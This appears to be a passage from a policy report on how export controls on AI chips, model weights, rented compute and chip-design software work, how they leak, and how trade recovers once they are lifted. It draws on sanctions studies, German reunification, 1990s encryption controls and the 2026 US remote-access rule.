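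The reason a government lifts sanctions may affect trade's recovery as much as how long the sanctions lasted. Some sanctions end because the target changed its policy or its rulers, and trade would then grow partly because relations had improved. If Washington dropped the chip controls in exchange for minerals while the two countries remained rivals, the recovery might be more like those that followed failed sanctions. The United States and China both belong to the WTO, which should help. But Beijing has already limited imports of chips that Washington agreed to sell, and such limits were evidently not common enough among other WTO members to cancel the benefit of membership.

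The finding on total bans would apply more directly if a war turned the chip controls into an embargo on all trade. The relevant period would then probably start with the embargo rather than in October 2022, at least for companies that had traded normally until the war. The 83% loss in wartime already includes the effect of embargoes, which governments at war usually impose, so adding the 58% loss under sanctions would count that effect twice.

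### Germany after the Wall

German reunification removed a trade barrier far more completely than any chip agreement is likely to. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. East and West Germany formed a monetary and economic union in July 1990 and became one country that October, with the same laws, taxes and courts.

*Tear Down this Wall* (Nitsch and Wolf, 2009) compares shipments across the former border between East and West Germany with shipments between regions on the same side, allowing for distance and for the borders between federal states. It uses records of goods moved by road, rail and water between 101 German regions from 1995 to 2004. Trade across the former border was 42% lower in 1995 and still 28% lower in 2004, 15 years after the Wall fell. A second set of records, with larger regions and more detailed categories of goods, gives 26% for 2004.

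Nitsch and Wolf conclude that the gap came from underlying conditions that change slowly or not at all, such as social and business networks and physical geography. No rule applied only to the old frontier, so a gap caused by leftover regulations should have disappeared once they allowed for state borders, and it did not. The gap also shrank steadily and was similar in both sets of records, whereas a statistical illusion should have stayed constant over time and differed between them.

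To estimate when the gap would close, they assumed that it would keep shrinking at the same rate until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. With the first set of records, their formula is

years after 2004 = ln(0.03 / 0.295) / ln(1 − 0.061) ≈ 36.

Here 0.295 is the size of the border effect in 2004 after allowing for travel times, 0.061 is its yearly rate of decline, and 0.03 is the level Nitsch and Wolf treat as zero. At that rate the effect halves about every 11 years. They report that recovery would take 33 to 42 years from 1989, ending between 2022 and 2031. But the calculation above gives 2040, and the same formula gives about 2038 with the second set of records. Their range therefore looks too optimistic on their own figures, although any projection this long from ten years of data is rough.

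The study also has no comparable figures from before Germany's division. If eastern and western regions already traded less with each other in the 1930s than distance would predict, the border did not cause the whole gap, and the gap may never close completely.

Poor transport explains only a small part of the gap. The German government planned 17 large projects to reconnect east and west, at a cost of about €38 billion. The train journey from Berlin to Hamburg took more than four hours in 1990 and two hours and 14 minutes in 1997, slightly less than in the 1930s. Yet using actual travel times instead of straight-line distances reduced the estimated border effect only slightly. Transport mattered more for some routes, as shipments on rivers and canals, which were ready to use at reunification, showed no significant border effect.

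Nitsch and Wolf could not test the effect of business networks directly, so they used migration between states as a stand-in, because migrants often keep contacts at home. Accounting for migration had little effect on the size of the gap, perhaps because westerners also moved often between western states. The evidence for business networks therefore comes mainly from ruling out other causes.

### Why lost trade is slow to return

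The German gap lasted longest, after a border had divided the country for more than 40 years. Trade also recovered more weakly after long sanctions than after short ones. These studies measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a rule for how many years of recovery follow each year of separation. But a longer separation would make recovery slower or weaker by giving companies more time to lose contacts and invest in alternatives.

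A buyer learns over years which supplier delivers on time, which engineer can fix a fault and how much credit the seller will give. When trade stops, the people who know these things change jobs and take the knowledge with them. Kwon and colleagues found that a complete sanction raised the yearly chance of trade between two countries stopping altogether by 4.3 percentage points and reduced the chance of it restarting by 5.3 points. After governments lifted the sanctions, the chance of a restart rose by 4.9 points, so many of these links could be rebuilt, though not all at once.

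Buyers who lose a supplier also spend money to replace it. *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies permanently reorganise their supply chains around other countries during long sanctions. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, for example, would have to pay again to return to Nvidia. The new supplier's spending also makes the switch harder to reverse. Once a chip factory exists, its owner does better to sell at any price that covers wages, power and materials than to close it, even if that price would never have justified building it. The old supplier may therefore have to charge less than it did before losing its customers to win them back.

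Distrust makes these investments harder to reverse. Glick and Taylor list diplomatic tension and leftover controls among the likely reasons for slow recovery after wars. Even if relations are polite, a buyer may fear that the ban will come back. Suppose switching back to a foreign chip costs K once and then saves S a year, and that the ban returns each year with probability p. The buyer can expect to trade for 1/p years before that happens. Ignoring interest, switching back pays only if

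S / p > K.

Suppose, with invented figures, that switching back to its old supplier would cost a company $50 million and save it $20 million a year. If the chance of a new ban is 10% a year, the company can expect ten years of savings, worth $200 million, and should switch. If the chance is 50% a year, with the same chips and prices, it can expect two years of savings, worth $40 million, and should stay with its new supplier.

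A buyer who can use both foreign and domestic chips has a cheaper option, which is to buy some foreign chips while they are available and keep enough domestic ones to survive another ban. Foreign chip sales would then recover quickly at first but stop well short of their old level. This option may suit large internet companies better than small ones, because large companies can afford to maintain two sets of software while small ones have to choose.

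Goods also differ in how easily buyers can replace the old supplier. In Germany, the border effect declined strongly for chemicals and machinery, where one producer's goods are often a poor substitute for another's. At the end of the period it was largest for bulk goods such as coal and ores, which buyers can get from many places. ASML's scanners are extremely hard to replace, so a Chinese factory that could not get a comparable machine at home would have good reason to order from ASML again, even if it expected another ban within a few years. Makers of ordinary chips and simpler tools would have more trouble winning their customers back.

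How governments lift a restriction can therefore affect how much trade returns. Washington, for example, extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule by only two months. The company in the example would save about $3 million in that time, far too little to justify spending $50 million. A repeal that only a new act of Congress could reverse would let buyers plan much further ahead.

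## How software, model weights and rented compute differ from shipped goods

Nearly all the evidence on how export bans leak and how trade recovers comes from physical goods, but model weights and rented compute work differently. A smuggler takes a new risk with every crate of chips, while someone who has stolen a model can share it with a thousand users at hardly more risk than with one. A buyer who loses a chip supplier keeps the chips already delivered, but a company that rents its chips can lose access to all of them within hours.

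### Copying, wear, remote switch-off and borders

How a ban works on software, model weights and rented compute depends on whether another copy costs anything, whether the good wears out, whether the seller can switch it off after delivery, and whether it crosses a border that officials can watch.

Chip smugglers pay the cost of evasion again for every chip, which keeps the price gap open, but someone who steals a model pays once and can then copy the file for almost nothing. If the theft cost $10 million (an invented figure) and 1,000 companies shared the cost, each would pay $10,000. Even a large model can be sent abroad quickly. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second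 connection could transfer in just over three hours. Running it is harder, because the user would need 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. Controls on chips therefore also limit what a country can do with a copied model.

Software and model weights do not wear out, whereas up to a tenth of accelerators may fail each year. But sellers cannot remotely switch off an accelerator that still works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that count their own calculations and stop when a licence runs out. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. No working prototype of a secure version exists. By the estimates Ansari cites, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have the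 feature. Work that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. The American chipmakers' trade body, SIA (2026), warns that rushing to require such features by law could damage foreign trust in American chips.

Design software has features of both a chip and a service. The customer installs the program, but it runs only with a digital key that the seller issues for a fixed period. BIS clarified its controls on certain software keys in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), so a seller may need an export licence to renew the key for a program that the customer already has.

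Customs officers can open a crate of chips but cannot pick out a model's weights from other encrypted traffic. With rented compute, only instructions and results cross the border. The best place to watch is the data centre, where the operator already records chip hours, power and network use for billing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such records with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software on tenants who disguise their work.

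### What the target still has after a cut-off

The table shows what would remain if a seller cut off a customer completely and the customer could not smuggle or buy a replacement. It assumes that 10% of chips fail each year, that design-software licences last three years and expire at evenly spread dates, and that the best chips keep improving at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

| Good | After one day | After one year | After five years |
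|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | All of them | 90% | 59%, each with about an eleventh of the power of the best new chip |
| Design software under licence | Installed programs, without support or updates | Programs with about two thirds of the keys | No valid keys, and old versions that may not suit new factory processes |
| Rented compute | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Copied model weights | The whole model | The whole model, a year old | The whole model, five years old |

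Nobody can recall copied weights, but they lose value as better models appear. How quickly they lose it depends on what other models the holder could get. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were three to six months behind the best closed models in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* puts the likely gap for Chinese models since then at up to nine months. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, a stolen American model would put its new owner ahead of them for about nine months. A thief would have to steal a new model that often to keep the lead, so security that stopped most thefts would still be useful. However, an old model can remain dangerous for tasks that don't get harder over time, such as finding known kinds of flaw in software that nobody has updated.

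A company that rents compute loses access to the chips when the rental ends, but it keeps the models it trained on them. Moonshot, for example, would still have Kimi K3 if it lost access to every overseas chip. Customers of a hosted model can also save its answers and train their own model on them, which is known as distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can let customers keep selected skills after they lose access to the service.

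### The remote-access rule, step by step

Chinese companies turned to overseas data centres when they could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. Large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly rented 32 racks in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*.

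The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, applies to the combined total of all the chips that a data centre makes available to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. By the National Law Review's count, 223 of the newer B300s would exceed the threshold. INF Tech's racks, at about 2.6 million TPP each, would total 83 million, nearly seven times the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings.

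Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that the chips are going to such a data centre. If the data centre will not show how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Singaporean tenant therefore could not simply train a model and hand it to a Chinese client. Product and content recommendation systems are exempt if the exporter reports them.

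The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026). Operators already providing such access must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI). This is a sharp change from May 2026, when BIS told data centres that they could, until further notice, keep using chips that should have had a licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

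A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report every month. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

BIS's legal authority is in doubt because the rule contradicts advice on computing services that BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now says a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Operators that relied on the older advice may therefore have broken the law without knowing it, and BIS wants them to report themselves. WilmerHale also notes that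 the new rule does not identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by continuing to serve its customers.

A lawsuit against the rule would be difficult because Section 1762, which lets BIS skip public comment, also exempts it from the ordinary court review of agency decisions. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had no power to issue the rule at all. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about that power if it became law.

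Foreign operators may comply with the controls whatever the courts decide, because they want to keep buying from Nvidia. That incentive could weaken in a war. If a blockade of Taiwan left Nvidia with nothing to sell, a neutral government might see little reason to make its data centres turn away Chinese tenants. BIS could not repossess the chips, and Chinese companies could keep using them until the hardware failed.

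### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on, mostly overseas, and usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then be delayed until the middle of 2027. Its rival Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

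The rule explains only part of these delays. One of the sources said GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete cut-off, but BIS may still license some access. These accounts all come from unnamed people, and a developer in trouble has reasons to blame the US government.

Other signs of a shortage are easier to observe. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free computing power for training, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Bankers also began to reconsider whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, was going to rent to ByteDance. But Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers in July, months before the rule, and engineers at three Chinese companies said shortages had repeatedly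 slowed their research over the past year.

Some developers hope to rent elsewhere, and Moonshot has been looking in Europe, but the rule applies to every country outside the United States. Others are considering local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. That might work for small jobs, but a large training run is hard to hide. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 H100s, about 22 times the threshold. To stay under it, a Chinese company that wanted as many would have to spread them over at least 22 data centres, but the rule would count them together if the company linked them to train one model.

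How much a developer loses depends on where it trains. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than most on overseas Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. DeepSeek has been training its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, losing rented chips would matter less, but capacity would still be short. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an education-technology founder said that companies building applications on existing models expect to lose very little, since few train their own.

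### Model weights and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, as described in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It did not cover openly released models, which anyone could already download.

Before BIS removed this control in November 2026, the US government had already shown that it could restrict a model without a control of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone on 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how companies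 and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. Its customers had been sending questions to Anthropic's computers, so they had no copy of their own. If the company had published the weights, the order would have come too late. The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's traditional position that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server. Even after the November repeal, foreign customers have no assurance that Washington will not issue another such order.

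Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on American models to keep open-weight ones in reserve. British and American government testers compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with the best closed models on a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Such a model would be a useful reserve for defenders, although attackers can use it too. Nobody can withdraw K3's weights, but the reserve will become outdated unless developers keep publishing new models. Most of the leading open models now come from China, so Beijing could limit the quality of other countries' reserves by restricting new releases.

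### American encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States once tried to control exports of software that was almost as easy to copy as model weights. Until the end of 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could export mass-market programs only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker must try. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with short keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke one of these short keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

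Strong encryption spread abroad despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. His supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

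The US government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. It moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a review. The controls had failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it, but they had worked better on ordinary users abroad, who used whatever encryption came with their browser.

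The controls also weakened security long after the government had loosened them. Programmers had built the weak methods into web servers and browsers, and many never removed them. In 2015, 15 years after most of the restrictions had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick a large share of supposedly secure websites and several major browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

The history of encryption controls is only a partial guide to AI models. The mathematics of encryption was public, and a few skilled programmers could write a good program on ordinary computers. Training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips and knowledge that companies keep secret, so a control on closed weights could last longer than the encryption controls did. Weights that a developer has already published are much more like encryption software.

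### The design-software restriction of 2025

With chip-design software, by contrast, the seller keeps control after delivery. When BIS imposed a licence requirement in late May 2025, the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, stopped sales and support in China and blocked some customers' access. They began restoring access within a day of BIS withdrawing the requirement on 2 July, which they could do without restarting factories or shipping goods.

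Trade recovered less smoothly. In September, Synopsys reported that quarterly revenue from its ready-made circuit designs had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. Its chief executive said the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China, but he also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of the company's own decisions, so it is unclear how much of the fall the restrictions caused. The case suggests how a restriction of a few weeks can cost a supplier more than a few weeks of sales. Engineers choose their tools and circuit blocks at the start of a project, and a supplier that is unavailable then may have to wait for the next project.

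The restriction lasted only five or six weeks, too short to test what would happen when keys expired, and customers with installed programs could keep designing for most of that time. If it had lasted three years, nearly all the keys in the example above would have expired, and Chinese companies would have had to choose between local programs and illegal copies. Keys also do not stop a supplier's own staff from helping a banned customer. Later that July, Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied technology to developers of supercomputers for China's military, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

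### Whether digital trade recovers faster

Access can return faster than shipments of goods. Anthropic and the design-software firms restored access almost as soon as Washington let them, whereas a buyer of accelerators might wait months for delivery. Rented compute can return just as quickly if the chips are still in place, but some operators in Southeast Asia began selling their chips after the November rule. If Washington withdrew the rule next year, Chinese companies would find less capacity there than before, and operators could add more only as fast as they could get chips and electricity.

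Prices may differ between countries even when buyers in each can get the same product. Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon (2014), in *Currency Unions, Product Introductions, and the Real Exchange Rate*, compared online prices for identical goods that Apple, IKEA, H&M and Zara sold in dozens of countries. Prices were nearly always the same within the euro area but often differed between countries with different currencies, even where the exchange rate was fixed. The companies kept these differences even though any shopper could see them. Gorodnichenko and Talavera (2017), in *Price Setting in Online Markets*, found that American and Canadian online prices adjusted to exchange-rate changes with a half-life of less than two months, faster than prices in ordinary shops.

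Both studies are about physical goods ordered online. A seller of software or computing power can separate markets more easily, because it can check each customer's account, payment card and location, and the customer often has nothing to resell. After a ban on a digital service ends, a price gap between American and Chinese customers could therefore continue for as long as the seller found it profitable and had no strong rival.

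Economists know less about sanctions on services than on goods, partly because customs officers don't record services. Financial flows offer an indirect comparison. In *You're Banned!*, Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017) used German central bank data and found that financial flows between Germany and sanctioned countries fell once sanctions began. Payments are as easy to send as files, but they pass through banks, which can lose their licences for breaking sanctions. Large cloud companies are in a similar position, which is a reason to expect sanctions on rented compute to hold better than sanctions on weights. The study does not show how quickly trade in rented compute would recover after sanctions end.

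Customers who regain access to a hosted model may still fear another ban. Under the earlier rule, they should switch back if S / p > K, where S is the yearly saving, p the yearly chance of a new ban and K the cost of switching. For a hosted model, K can be very small, because a programmer may only need to send the same questions to another company. Suppose K is $100,000 and S is $1 million. Even with a 50% chance of a new ban each year, the expected saving before the next ban is $2 million, so the customer should return. But the rule leaves out losses during the interruption. A hospital or a power company that relied on the model to defend its network could lose far more than $1 million in 19 days, and might pay for a second supplier or run its own open-weight model instead.

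K is much larger for customers who have rebuilt their programs around a rival's software, as DeepSeek has been doing by moving from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors they expect Chinese developers to rely more on Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times. If those developers have rebuilt their training software around Huawei's chips by the time Washington allows remote access again, they may rent Nvidia's chips only for jobs that Huawei's cannot do.

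Laws can also keep a market closed after the original ban ends. In March 2022, soon after many Western software companies began leaving Russia, President Vladimir Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure from 2025. Western sellers could not win back that business just by resuming service. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer AI models to the public to follow its content and security rules, and it restricts the transfer of some data abroad. American companies have added barriers too, and OpenAI has blocked developers in China since 2024. If Washington lifted every control on rented compute and models, Chinese developers could be training on chips in Malaysia within days, but the Chinese public would probably still have no lawful access to the leading American models.
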